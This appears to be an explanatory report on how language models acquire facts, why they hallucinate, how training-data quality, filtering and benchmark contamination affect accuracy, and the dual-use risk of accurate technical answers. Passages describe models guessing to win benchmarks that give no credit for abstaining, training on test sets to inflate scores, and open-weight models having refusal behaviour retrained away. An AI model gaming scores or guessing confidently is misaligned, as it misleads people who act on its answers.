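# Training-Data Quality, Chatbot Accuracy and Dangerous Technical Instructions from Specialised Models

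## How a chatbot acquires knowledge, and what accuracy and data quality mean

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude answers questions in ordinary language. It is built on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text (the training corpus) to predict which piece of text comes next. The model's knowledge of chemistry or physics lies in billions of numerical parameters adjusted during training, not in a table of facts that a person could open and correct. The quality of its answers therefore depends heavily on the training text. This gives developers a reason to build specialised models on better data, since a model trained on more and cleaner chemistry data should make fewer mistakes in chemistry. The same reliability could also help a person who wants to hurt somebody. Weighing these two effects requires understanding how a model acquires facts and what "accurate" and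 "good data" mean.

### One fact, from document to answer

Suppose a laboratory handbook contains the sentence "Benzoic acid melts at 122 °C." Benzoic acid is a common food preservative, and students often measure its melting point in introductory courses.

Before training, developers gather documents, mostly from the web, remove duplicates and unwanted material, and cut the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. Classifiers used to select documents wrongly reject some good ones, which then contribute nothing to the model. For example, the compilers of ChemPile, a large open collection of chemistry text, trained a classifier to pick chemistry papers out of an archive of life-science literature. Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2025) report in *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* that it scored 0.77 against experts' labels, where 1 would be perfect.

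Next comes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model receives the sentence up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then nudges the parameters so that the token which really followed becomes a little more probable. Over the whole corpus, it drives down a quantity called the loss:

L = −Σ log P(token | all the tokens before it)

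If the model gives "122" a probability of one half, that token adds about 0.7 to the loss (using natural logarithms and treating the number as one token). At a probability of one in a hundred, it adds about 4.6. The loss doesn't depend on whether the number is correct, so if the handbook had printed 212 by mistake, training would have pushed the model towards 212 just as hard.

A model rarely learns a usable fact from seeing one sentence once. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained models on invented biographies. The models first learned the overall distribution of answers, then stopped improving for a while, and only later linked specific answers to specific people. By analogy, a model would learn that a temperature follows "melts at" well before it learned that benzoic acid melts at 122 °C.

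Zucchet and colleagues distinguish memorisation of a particular sentence from knowledge, which carries over to wordings the model has not seen. A model that completes the handbook's sentence but fails on "At what temperature does benzoic acid turn liquid?" has only memorised the sentence. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reviews experiments suggesting that a fact needs to appear in several wordings during pretraining before the model can recall it in answer to a question, and that the model gradually forgets the fact unless later text repeats it.

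Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into a chatbot by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, in this case questions paired with good answers. They usually also apply reinforcement learning, in which people or automatic checks score the model's outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the melting point example, this stage mostly teaches the model the form of the answer, a number with its unit. Fine-tuning is a poor way to add many facts, because Zucchet and colleagues found in their experiments with invented people that fine-tuning on new individuals quickly damaged what the model had learned about the old ones.

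When a user asks about benzoic acid, the model generates the reply token by token from its probabilities, without looking anything up. If the association is weak, the reply may well be a wrong figure such as "132 °C", given in the same fluent and assured tone as a correct answer. Researchers call such a plausible, confidently stated falsehood a hallucination. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they reply, which helps most in mathematics and other formal subjects where each step can be checked, but recalling a melting point involves no such steps.

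### Answers that rest on a document or a tool

A chatbot can look up the number instead of relying on its parameters. With retrieval, the surrounding software turns the question into a search, fetches a few passages from the web or a private library, and gives them to the model with the question. The model still predicts tokens, but "122 °C" is now in the text it is continuing, and copying a number from a nearby line is much easier than recalling it from training. A tool can simplify the model's task further. If the model sends the compound's name to a chemical database and passes on the value that comes back, it only needs to form the query correctly.

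The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Two products built on the same model can therefore differ a good deal in accuracy.

With retrieval, a chatbot's accuracy depends less on its training corpus and more on the documents it searches. The search may return a page about a different compound, the page may be wrong, or the model may misread a table or give a value learned in training instead. However, retrieval gives the user a document to check, which an answer from memory does not provide.

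### What makes training data good

Data quality has no agreed definition. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, notes that most studies use the term to mean correctness or cleanness, while some also include variety and others treat variety as a separate property. For questions about technical accuracy, it helps to divide data quality into five parts.

Correctness is about whether a statement is true, so a page that gives benzoic acid's melting point as 212 °C instead of 122 °C is incorrect. Cleanliness is about the condition of the text. A page may have the right value in a table, but if the extraction software shifts a column, the corpus lists 122 °C beside another substance.

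Coverage is what the corpus contains. A corpus may hold thousands of pages on benzoic acid and none on an obscure related compound, and cleaning the data cannot add the missing pages. Coverage of chemistry is very uneven. By Alampara and colleagues' count, the largest dataset in ChemPile is roughly three million times the size of the smallest. They also point out that chemists rely on tacit knowledge, such as how to troubleshoot a procedure or sense that it is about to go wrong, and that nobody has written much of it down.

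Repetition in training data can teach a model both facts and errors. Ten textbooks that state a compound's melting point in different ways help the model learn it, but a thousand copies of a supplier's misprint teach it the wrong value. Removing every duplicate is not necessarily the best remedy. *LLM360 K2* (2025) cites a comparison in which deduplicating a whole web corpus gave worse training results than deduplicating it in separate parts, perhaps because people copy good documents more often than bad ones.

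Freshness concerns facts that change. Until May 2019 the kilogram was the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris; since then a fixed value of the Planck constant has defined it. Decades of older text, correct when written, still describe the cylinder. Training on new text does not simply overwrite the old fact. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) retrained models on a changed fact. The models gave the new answer to an open question but still confirmed the old answer when asked whether it was right.

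These parts can conflict. Wu warns that strict quality filters may remove rare subject knowledge. A filter that discards any text to which a general model assigns low probability will remove garbled pages, but may also remove a sound page of crystallographic notation, raising correctness while reducing coverage. *Towards Next-Generation LLM Training* (2026) describes how developers check their data with automatic measures of format, duplication and fluency, with scores from a strong reference model, and by reading samples. All of these checks can miss a single wrong digit in a well-written paragraph.

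Quality in this sense also has little to do with how dangerous a text is. The checklist in *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) includes "safe" as a criterion for pretraining text, but there the word means containing little toxic language and little personal data. A correct, clean and informative paper on a hazardous subject would score well.

### Accuracy on questions, on procedures, and at the edge of knowledge

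The simplest measure of accuracy is the share of closed questions, those with one short correct answer, that a model gets right. These scores are easy to collect and compare, but they depend on the question format. Blind guessing earns 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options. Choosing an answer is also easier than producing one. Davidson and colleagues found that models could reliably recognise a correct statement before they could generate it. A good multiple-choice score in chemistry is therefore weaker evidence than it appears of what the model will write when it isn't given options.

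A procedure is harder again, because the steps depend on each other. Take ten steps, each of which the model gets right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the chance that the whole procedure is correct is

0.95 × 0.95 × … (ten times) = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

So a model that scores very well on individual questions still gets the procedure wrong four times in ten. Each step would have to be about 99.5% reliable for the whole procedure to be right 95% of the time.

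The 60% figure depends on assumptions that may not hold. If errors cluster in certain procedures, more than 60% of procedures will be fully correct. Some errors also don't affect the outcome, and an expert will catch others. If an experienced chemist notices and repairs half of the mistakes, the effective reliability of each step rises to 97.5% and that of the whole procedure to about 78%. The same text is less reliable for a novice, who catches fewer mistakes and may also stumble on tacit steps that the written answer leaves out.

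A chatbot should also be able to decline when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 80 right, while another answers 70, gets 68 right and says "I don't know" to the other 30. The usual score counts correct answers, so the first model wins, even though 20 of its answers are false and only 2 of the second model's are. The second model is probably better for someone who will act on the answer. Training models to abstain well is difficult. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that training models to decline when they lacked the answer carried over well to some types of hallucination and poorly to others. Models with access to search can still invent an answer based on a false premise. The benchmark *HopRefusalBench* (August 2026) tests for this by running the same models with and without a search tool.

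Both of these works use "refusal" when a model declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge. Safety researchers use the same word when a model declines because the answer might do harm. "Abstention" is the clearer term for the first case, so that "refusal" can refer only to the second.

### Four ways to specialise a model

The most thorough way to make a model strong in one field is to pretrain it from scratch on that field's text, which lets the developers control everything it learns from. But few fields have enough text to teach a model general language and reasoning as well as the subject, and pretraining is expensive. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of building a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, though a small single-field model costs far less.

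Continued pretraining starts from an existing general model and resumes next-token prediction on new text, say several million chemistry papers. It needs only raw text, with no questions and answers written by experts. The main risk is that the model loses earlier abilities. Mixing some of the original data back in only partly prevents this, according to the review of earlier work in *Domain Adaptation of Foundation LLMs for e-Commerce* (2025). *IKnow* (Zhang, Mai and Flek, 2025) notes that naive continued pretraining of a finished chatbot is known to weaken its ability to follow instructions.

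Fine-tuning on a field's questions and answers needs much less data and computing. Developers can freeze most of the model's layers and train only the last few. Fine-tuning works better for a well-defined task, such as predicting whether a compound dissolves in water, than for adding a large amount of knowledge.

The remaining method connects the model to a field's databases, search engines, calculators or laboratory software without changing its parameters. Its information stays as current as the database, and an engineer can correct an error by editing one entry. This requires extra infrastructure, and the model must still have learned enough about the subject to form the right query and interpret the results. In practice, developers combine these methods. A chemistry assistant might undergo continued pretraining on papers and fine-tuning on expert answers, then look up physical constants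 in a database.

### A wrong answer and a right answer can both do harm

A chatbot's wrong answer can injure a user who means no harm. Suppose a student asks how to dilute a strong acid. The safe rule is to add the acid to the water, because water poured onto concentrated acid can boil and spit. If the chatbot reverses the rule, the student may be burned. Better data, retrieval and declining to answer when unsure all reduce this risk.

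An accurate answer is dangerous when it helps a user who intends harm. Much technical information is dual-use knowledge, meaning that it serves legitimate work but could also serve an attack, so an improvement made for working chemists is, in principle, available to others. Bengio and colleagues also list malfunctions and malicious use as separate categories of risk.

In the ten-step example, one wrong step may be enough to injure an honest user, whereas a malicious novice attempting a difficult and dangerous project generally needs most of the steps to work. A moderately accurate model may therefore be a real hazard to honest users but only modestly helpful to malicious novices. Greater accuracy would make it safer for honest users and more useful to malicious novices. A skilled malicious user, who can repair faulty steps, would benefit even from a less accurate model.

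Whether a correct answer adds to the danger depends on what the person could have done without it. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more successful people are with an AI system than they would be with ordinary resources such as web search. If 30 in 100 people would complete a task with a search engine and 35 in 100 with the chatbot, the uplift is five percentage points. A chatbot that accurately repeats what any library offers may provide almost no uplift.

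Developers limit misuse partly by fine-tuning chatbots to refuse some requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) uses a working definition of refusal that includes replies that look helpful but withhold the core of what the user wanted. Refusing a legitimate request is called over-refusal, and it creates safety risks too, because a student who is refused an answer to the question about acid may guess.

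Refusal is weakest in models whose developers have given up control of them. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model. This lets a university adapt the model to its own field at low cost and keep its data in-house. But the download does not include the filters that the developer runs around its own chatbot, and later users can change the model's habits of refusal through further training.

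## What theory predicts about data and errors

Learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what a program can infer from examples, shows that a chatbot trained only on true statements can still make false ones. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a model which predicts text well will invent certain kinds of facts even if its training text contains no errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. *Nature* published their revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026.

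### Why good prediction leads to invention

Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich at a particular place last Tuesday. The web contains many such sentences, so a model that predicts text well has to give them substantial probability. But almost any such sentence that the model makes up will be false.

This sort of good prediction is called calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. A language model is calibrated, roughly, if it produces each kind of statement about as often as its training source does. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration. If a model gave a large group of texts too much probability, lowering that probability would reduce the loss, so a well-fitted model has little imbalance of this kind left. OpenAI found that the GPT-4 base model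 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that reinforcement learning made it less so, which fits this argument.

If half of all remarks about lunch describe a lunch that nobody mentions anywhere else, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it writes about.

### Writing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it

Kalai and colleagues generalise this by comparing two tasks, writing a text and judging whether a text is valid. For the judging task they imagine a test with two kinds of items in equal number: texts drawn from an error-free training source, and plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. It labels a text "valid" if that probability is above 1/e, where e is the number of plausible falsehoods. They then prove that

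err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − v/e − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- err is the probability that the model writes a falsehood when it generates text;
- err_iiv is the share of items in the judging test ("Is It Valid") that the model labels wrongly;
- v is the number of valid texts, and e the number of plausible falsehoods;
- δ is miscalibration, the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it labels valid and the total that the training source gives to the same texts.

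The proof covers the two ways a model can fail the judging test. If the model labels a falsehood "valid", it gives that falsehood a probability above 1/e. The test includes the same falsehood with probability only 1/(2e), so the model writes it at least twice as often as the test includes it, which gives the factor of 2. If the model labels a true text "invalid", it gives too little probability to a text the source produces. A calibrated model must put the missing probability on other texts whose probability is no more than 1/e. Valid texts can take at most v/e of it, because there are only v of them. The rest goes to falsehoods.

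A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so v/e is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the model mislabels 15% of the test items and δ is 0.02, it will give false answers at least 2 × 0.15 − 0.005 − 0.02 = 27.5% of the time. The bound implies that a calibrated model that labels the items badly must give some false answers, but it doesn't guarantee that a model that labels them well will give none.

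### Facts that appear only once

It is hardest to judge whether a statement is true when the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays. Suppose a corpus mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions concern people whose birthday appears only once. A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing uses that share, 20%, to estimate the chance that the next mention will concern somebody new. If users ask about people as often as the text mentions them, about one question in five will concern a person whose birthday is not in the corpus. The model can then only guess among 365 dates, and it will nearly always be wrong.

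The model may well have memorised the birthdays of the 200 people, but their number matters because it indicates how many other people are missing from the training data. Experiments by Zucchet and colleagues on invented biographies suggest that a model often fails to learn a fact it has seen only once, so the real error rate is likely to be higher.

The full theorem holds with a probability of at least 99%:

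err ≥ sr − 2/e − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − δ

Here sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once (the singleton rate), e is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, n is the number of training examples and ln is the natural logarithm. The term with n allows for chance in the sampling and is large for small corpora. With 1,000 examples it is about 2.4, so the floor falls below zero and the birthday example only illustrates the idea. If the singleton rate is still 20%, the floor is about 8% minus δ for a million examples and about 18% minus δ for 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to roughly the singleton rate, so for large corpora the floor is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

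The theorem assumes that the training examples are independent draws from one source, that they contain no errors, and that users' questions come from the same source. It also assumes that each fact has a single wording and that each correct answer is chosen at random, independently of the others. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors if the corpus contains falsehoods, if facts have several wordings or if users ask unusual questions.

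The assumption of randomness fits some technical facts better than others. A supplier's catalogue number for a chemical is as arbitrary as a birthday. A melting point is less so, because chemists can roughly estimate it from the compound's structure. Ohm's law is not arbitrary, and it appears in thousands of documents. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that recur in the training data or follow a rule. On this theory, a chemistry model should be fairly dependable on principles and common substances but weak on rarely documented facts, such as a value that one paper reported for an obscure compound.

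The theorem assumes a perfect corpus, so it also explains why clean data alone cannot remove errors. Correcting every misprint among the 1,000 mentions of birthdays would still leave 200 that occur once, and it would not add the people who are missing. Adding more text may not remove the errors either. Kalai and Vempala note that in many large collections, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows, because new text brings new rare items.

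Adding "I don't know" examples to the corpus does not solve the problem either, according to the 2026 version. A plausible reason is that people who write down a birthday usually know it. A base model learns how often writers give an answer and copies that frequency without having their knowledge.

### Errors with other causes

The seen-once argument does not explain why chatbots became notorious for inventing references. Authors, libraries and search engines list a published article's title many times, so the theorem predicts few errors about titles. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to poor models, meaning that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. This explanation is reasonable, but the part of the theory that makes numerical predictions does not cover these errors.

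Errors in counting letters are a clearer case of a poor model. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which hides the spelling. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. The two models presumably learned from similar text, so better data does not explain the difference.

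Old models that predicted each word from the previous two had a similar defect. They could not determine whether "was completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind", because the pronoun at the start of the sentence was more than two words back. When the two versions are equally common, such a model is wrong at least half the time, whatever data it was trained on.

Kalai and colleagues list three further causes:

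- Some problems are too hard to compute, such as decrypting a message without the key.
- Some questions look unlike anything in the corpus. Asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a model may go wrong because few people ask it in that form.
- The corpus contains false statements, and the model repeats them.

Data cleaning acts directly on false statements in the training data. Kalai and colleagues offer no theorem about the errors models copy from these statements, but they note that post-training reduces some copied errors, such as popular misconceptions. Experiments that plant errors in a corpus are needed to measure how much false statements affect a model's accuracy.

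### How much cleaner data is worth

Developers who cannot remove every error still need to know whether to spend money on cleaning text or on collecting more of it. Scaling laws, formulas fitted to many training runs, predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of data. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a quality term to the best known of these formulas, the Chinchilla law:

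L = A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ) + E

L is the loss on text the model has not seen, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. Q is data quality, which ranges from just above 0 to 1 and in these experiments equals the share of undamaged documents. E is the loss that remains however large the model and corpus become. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from training runs.

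Subramanyam and colleagues trained small models on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of web text. They prepared seven versions of the data at each size, with between 0% and 50% of the documents damaged, and repeated every run three times. They damaged a document by replacing half of its tokens with random ones. They ran similar experiments on English-to-German translation, but blanked out tokens instead. The fit gave β ≈ 0.40 and γ ≈ 0.40 for web text, and β ≈ 0.25 and γ ≈ 0.17 for translation. They used only one model size for each task, so they did not estimate A or α, and their E absorbs the effect of model size. Their suggestion that cleaner data permits smaller models is therefore based on the formula, not on a comparison of models of different sizes.

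In the formula, repairing a corpus in which half the documents are damaged raises Q from 0.5 to 1. To lower the loss by the same amount with more text of the old quality, a developer would need 2^(γ/β) times as many tokens, or about 2 times as many for web text and 1.6 times as many for translation. One billion clean tokens of web text should thus lower the loss about as much as two billion tokens of which half are damaged.

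The measured losses agree with this and also show that more text can compensate for damaged text. With a billion tokens, the loss was 3.82 on clean text and about 3.95 on half-damaged text. With ten billion half-damaged tokens it was 3.67, lower than with a billion clean ones. In a field with little text, developers cannot compensate for errors by adding more, so cleaning should matter more for a specialised model than for a general one.

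Because γ is well below 1, Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that models tolerate moderate corruption. The exchange rate supports a less optimistic reading for web text. Since γ and β are almost equal, a damaged document adds almost nothing, and the formula predicts nearly the same loss whether the developer keeps such documents or deletes them. Repairing or replacing them lowers the predicted loss.

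Random tokens are much more like the garbled output of bad extraction software than like a false statement. Text with a misprinted melting point is still clean in this sense, and the error would barely change the average loss. The law therefore measures the value of clean text but gives almost no information about the value of correct text. It also predicts loss, which does not translate directly into a chemistry score.

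### Tests that reward guessing

Developers try to remove the base model's false answers in the later stages of training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's own tests undermine this effort by rewarding guesses. The usual score gives nothing for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average and an abstention scores none. Guessing therefore gives a better expected score at any level of confidence. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the other gave at most partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose data, methods and models, so the incentive to guess also affects the chatbot that the public uses.

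Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show that ranking models by accuracy alone can favour one that rarely abstains. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article that accompanied the preprint, reports that the company's o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong and almost never abstained. A small version of GPT-5 got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the GPT-5 model scores −4.

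Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. For example, a correct answer could earn 1 point, "I don't know" could earn 0, and a wrong answer could lose t/(1 − t) points. A model should then answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so an answer that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and abstaining is better.

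The 2026 version tested the idea on four leading models of late 2025, using a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The table gives the results on SimpleQA under ordinary marking. The shares of wrong answers were calculated by subtraction from the published scores.

| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
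|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the marking scheme, the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. Without the check, all four scored below zero when a mistake lost 3 or 9 points, even though the instructions stated the penalty. A model that always abstained would have scored higher.

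This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard. It is weaker evidence that the scores cause today's hallucinations, because the experiment did not compare models trained under different marking schemes. Kalai and colleagues also concede that ordinary tests have the advantage of resembling real use. A chemist who asks for a melting point, for example, rarely says how serious a wrong answer would be.

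### Where the theory stops

The lower bound on errors applies to base models that answer from memory. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucination is not inevitable for other systems. A program that answered from a database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It would, however, be badly calibrated as a model of text, as the theorem requires. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, deliberately made a model less calibrated by shifting its probability towards facts it had learned well, and it hallucinated less.

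Kalai and Vempala's original framework covers a narrow setting. *Innovation* (2026) notes that it has no prompts and that it counts any statement absent from the source of the training text as a hallucination. By that standard, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a true statement that isn't in Wikipedia. Kalai and colleagues added prompts in a 2025 extension.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies a different idealised case, in which a program sees an endless stream of valid examples and must learn to produce new ones. For a wide class of languages, such a program makes only finitely many errors. Other collections of languages can be learned only if the program is allowed to keep making errors at some rate, and some cannot be learned at any error rate. So errors need not continue forever in principle, but no chemistry corpus provides an endless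 stream of valid examples.

Reasoning can correct errors that come from a poor model, such as miscounting letters, but it cannot supply a birthday that was missing from the training data. Retrieval can supply it if someone has published it where the search looks. If the search finds nothing, the model must still either guess or abstain, and a test that gives no credit for abstaining favours guessing.

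## Experiments that change the training data and measure the answers

Theory predicts that a model will invent rarely documented facts even if its corpus contains no errors, but it gives little idea of how much a better corpus improves the answers. Researchers measure this by training several models that differ only in their training text and giving them all the same tests. Such experiments are expensive, so most use models with a few hundred million to a few billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind public chatbots. Most also test general knowledge and reading, not chemistry or physics.

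### Scoring web pages for quality

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that includes a great deal of spam, navigation menus and garbled text. Developers usually filter it with a quality classifier, a small program that scores every page. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Developers choose a small reference set of good text and draw an equal number of pages from the crawl. Another program turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its content, and the classifier learns to use these numbers to tell the two groups apart. A page's score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the page belongs to the reference set. Developers keep the top-scoring fraction, for example 10%.

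For an ideal classifier, the score is

s = p_ref / (p_ref + p_web)

where p_ref is how common that kind of page is in the reference set and p_web is how common it is in the crawl. A kind of page that makes up 4% of both scores 0.5. One that makes up 1% of the reference set and 0.05% of the crawl scores about 0.95, although it is less typical of the reference set. The score therefore rewards being unlike the ordinary web as well as being like good text. The classifier never checks whether a statement is true.

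Two collections from 2024 are the usual points of comparison. For FineWeb-Edu, the language model Llama 3 70B rated the educational value of pages from 0 to 5, and a smaller classifier learned to predict the ratings. The reference set for DCLM (DataComp-LM) combined synthetic instructions and answers with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Its developers kept about 1% of the crawl, which still left 3.8 trillion tokens.

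Two groups have since compared these collections, each using the same model and number of training tokens for every collection. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. Mi, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *AI can Autonomously Evolve Pretraining Data Curation*, trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 18 benchmarks. Both averages are out of 100, but the benchmarks differ, so scores are comparable only within a column.

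| Training text | Niklaus and colleagues | Mi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 13.8 | 42.4 |
| Ultra-FineWeb, another filtered collection | 13.0 | 36.3 |
| FineWeb-Edu | not tested | 36.5 |
| FineWeb pages rated 4 or 5 for education | 11.8 | not tested |
| FineWeb pages rated 0 or 1 for education | 8.8 | not tested |

The last two rows are the fairest test of a classifier because both sets of pages come from the same collection. Training on the highly rated pages produced a clearly better model.

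Mi and colleagues also tested cleaning separately from selection. They took 672 billion tokens of academic web text on mathematics, computing, medicine and other sciences, and had a language model remove noise and repair the formatting. The cleaned corpus was a quarter smaller and scored 44.1, about 4 points more than the uncleaned text. That puts the uncleaned text at about 40.2, already well above FineWeb-Edu. Its subject matter probably explains much of that lead, since several of the 18 tests are medical or scientific exams.

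Data selection can also have unexpected effects. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on ever smaller and higher-scoring slices of a crawl. As the slice shrank, scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose. But the models often became worse at predicting the reference text, sometimes worse than a model trained on the whole crawl. With a mathematical reference set, the science scores fell once the slice became very small, probably because the selected pages were too specialised.

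### Filters that favour exam questions

A benchmark measures knowledge only if the model has not already seen its questions and answers. Web copies of the questions can enter the training text, which is called benchmark contamination. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) found in *GAPERON* that quality filters can worsen this contamination.

The group, at the French research institute Inria, mixed 35 benchmark questions with their answers into 99,965 ordinary web pages. The questions came from MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and GPQA (difficult science questions). Four classifiers ranked all 100,000 documents. DCLM's classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's also ranked the questions highly, but less consistently. The group's own classifier, trained on ratings of accuracy, clarity and depth, did not noticeably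 favour them. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of pages, a leaked question that passes the filter becomes about 20 times as common in the corpus as it was in the crawl.

Godey and colleagues suggest that style explains the difference. DCLM's reference set consists largely of questions with direct answers, which leaked exam questions closely resemble. The test used only 35 questions, but searches of real corpora gave similar results. The Allen Institute for AI filtered the data for its open model OLMo 1 with another classifier and used DCLM text for OLMo 2. Godey and colleagues found 1% of MMLU's questions word for word in OLMo 1's training data and 24% in OLMo 2's. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) similarly reports that 27.7% of MMLU's entries overlap with DCLM's collection, and that most benchmarks overlap less with an unfiltered crawl from 2025. DCLM also covers many years of crawls, so the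 filter is not the only possible cause.

Other searches found far less overlap with benchmarks. In *FLUX* (2026), only 243 of about 62 million documents matched any of nine benchmarks. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports that nine of 12 benchmarks had matches for fewer than 0.3% of their questions. These results disagree less with the higher figures than they appear to. The *FLUX* figure is a share of the corpus, and a few documents can hold many questions: 117 documents matched 322 MMLU items. The *Lexical Imprint* figure comes from samples of up to a million documents, a small part of a full corpus. The other three benchmarks in that paper, including MMLU, overlapped most with FineWeb-Edu, but the matches were shared passages, not leaked answers. *K2-Horizon* (2026) also reports little contamination, but notes that a search for matching words misses paraphrased or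 translated questions.

Leaked test questions can raise scores, but the size of the effect is uncertain. OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.2 points higher on the MMLU questions found in its corpus than on the rest. If leaks caused the whole gap, they would add about 1.5 points to the overall MMLU score (6.2 × 0.24, the share of questions found in the corpus). But Godey and colleagues' own 8-billion-parameter model, trained on a different mix of text, showed the same gap, so the questions that people copy onto the web may simply be easier.

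The same group then deliberately trained models on benchmark test sets, which raised MMLU scores from 52% to 65% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 52% to 80% for a 24-billion-parameter one. The smaller model matched the average benchmark scores of Qwen2-7B, an open-weight model from China, only when test data made up 16% of its final training mix, so accidental leaks alone probably don't produce large gaps in scores. Its score on CareQA, a medical test left out of the training data, also rose, from 39% to 56%. The model had presumably learned how to answer exam questions, and perhaps some medicine from the other tests.

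These findings weaken the claim that better data gives better scores. DCLM has the highest scores in both columns of the table above, but its classifier also favours exam-like text the most. On the rough estimate above, there are too few leaked answers to explain its 6-point lead over FineWeb-Edu, but practice with the exam format could explain more of it. Conversely, Godey and colleagues' filtered 8-billion-parameter model scored below comparable models on science benchmarks, yet a larger model rated its continuations of new scientific abstracts above those of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. The ratings covered qualities such as coherence and style, and the larger model did not check facts, so they are not evidence of accuracy either.

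*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) points out that contamination may lead developers to keep a worse version of a model, because it inflates the benchmark scores they use to choose between saved versions. Nemotron's developers therefore checked their later-stage training data for copied questions and used a language model to check for paraphrased ones.

### Rewriting text instead of selecting it

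Filtering discards text, whereas rewriting keeps a page's content and changes its form. Niklaus and colleagues, mostly at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, compared ways of rewriting web pages. For each run, a language model (the generator) rewrote pages according to an instruction. The group mixed the rewritten pages half and half with ordinary web pages and trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens of the mixture. The table shows the trained models' average scores over 12 benchmarks when a 1-billion-parameter generator rewrote FineWeb pages with high educational ratings.

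| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems with solutions, plus web pages | 15.3 |
| Tables with a question and answer, plus web pages | 14.8 |
| Varied questions and answers, plus web pages | 14.6 |
| Lists of frequently asked questions, plus web pages | 14.5 |
| Step-by-step tutorials, plus web pages | 14.3 |
| DCLM alone | 13.8 |
| Encyclopaedia-style paraphrases, plus web pages | 13.1 |
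| Highly rated FineWeb pages alone | 11.8 |

Turning pages into exercises and structured explanations gave the best results. Paraphrasing the pages in formal English helped less but still gave better results than the original pages alone.

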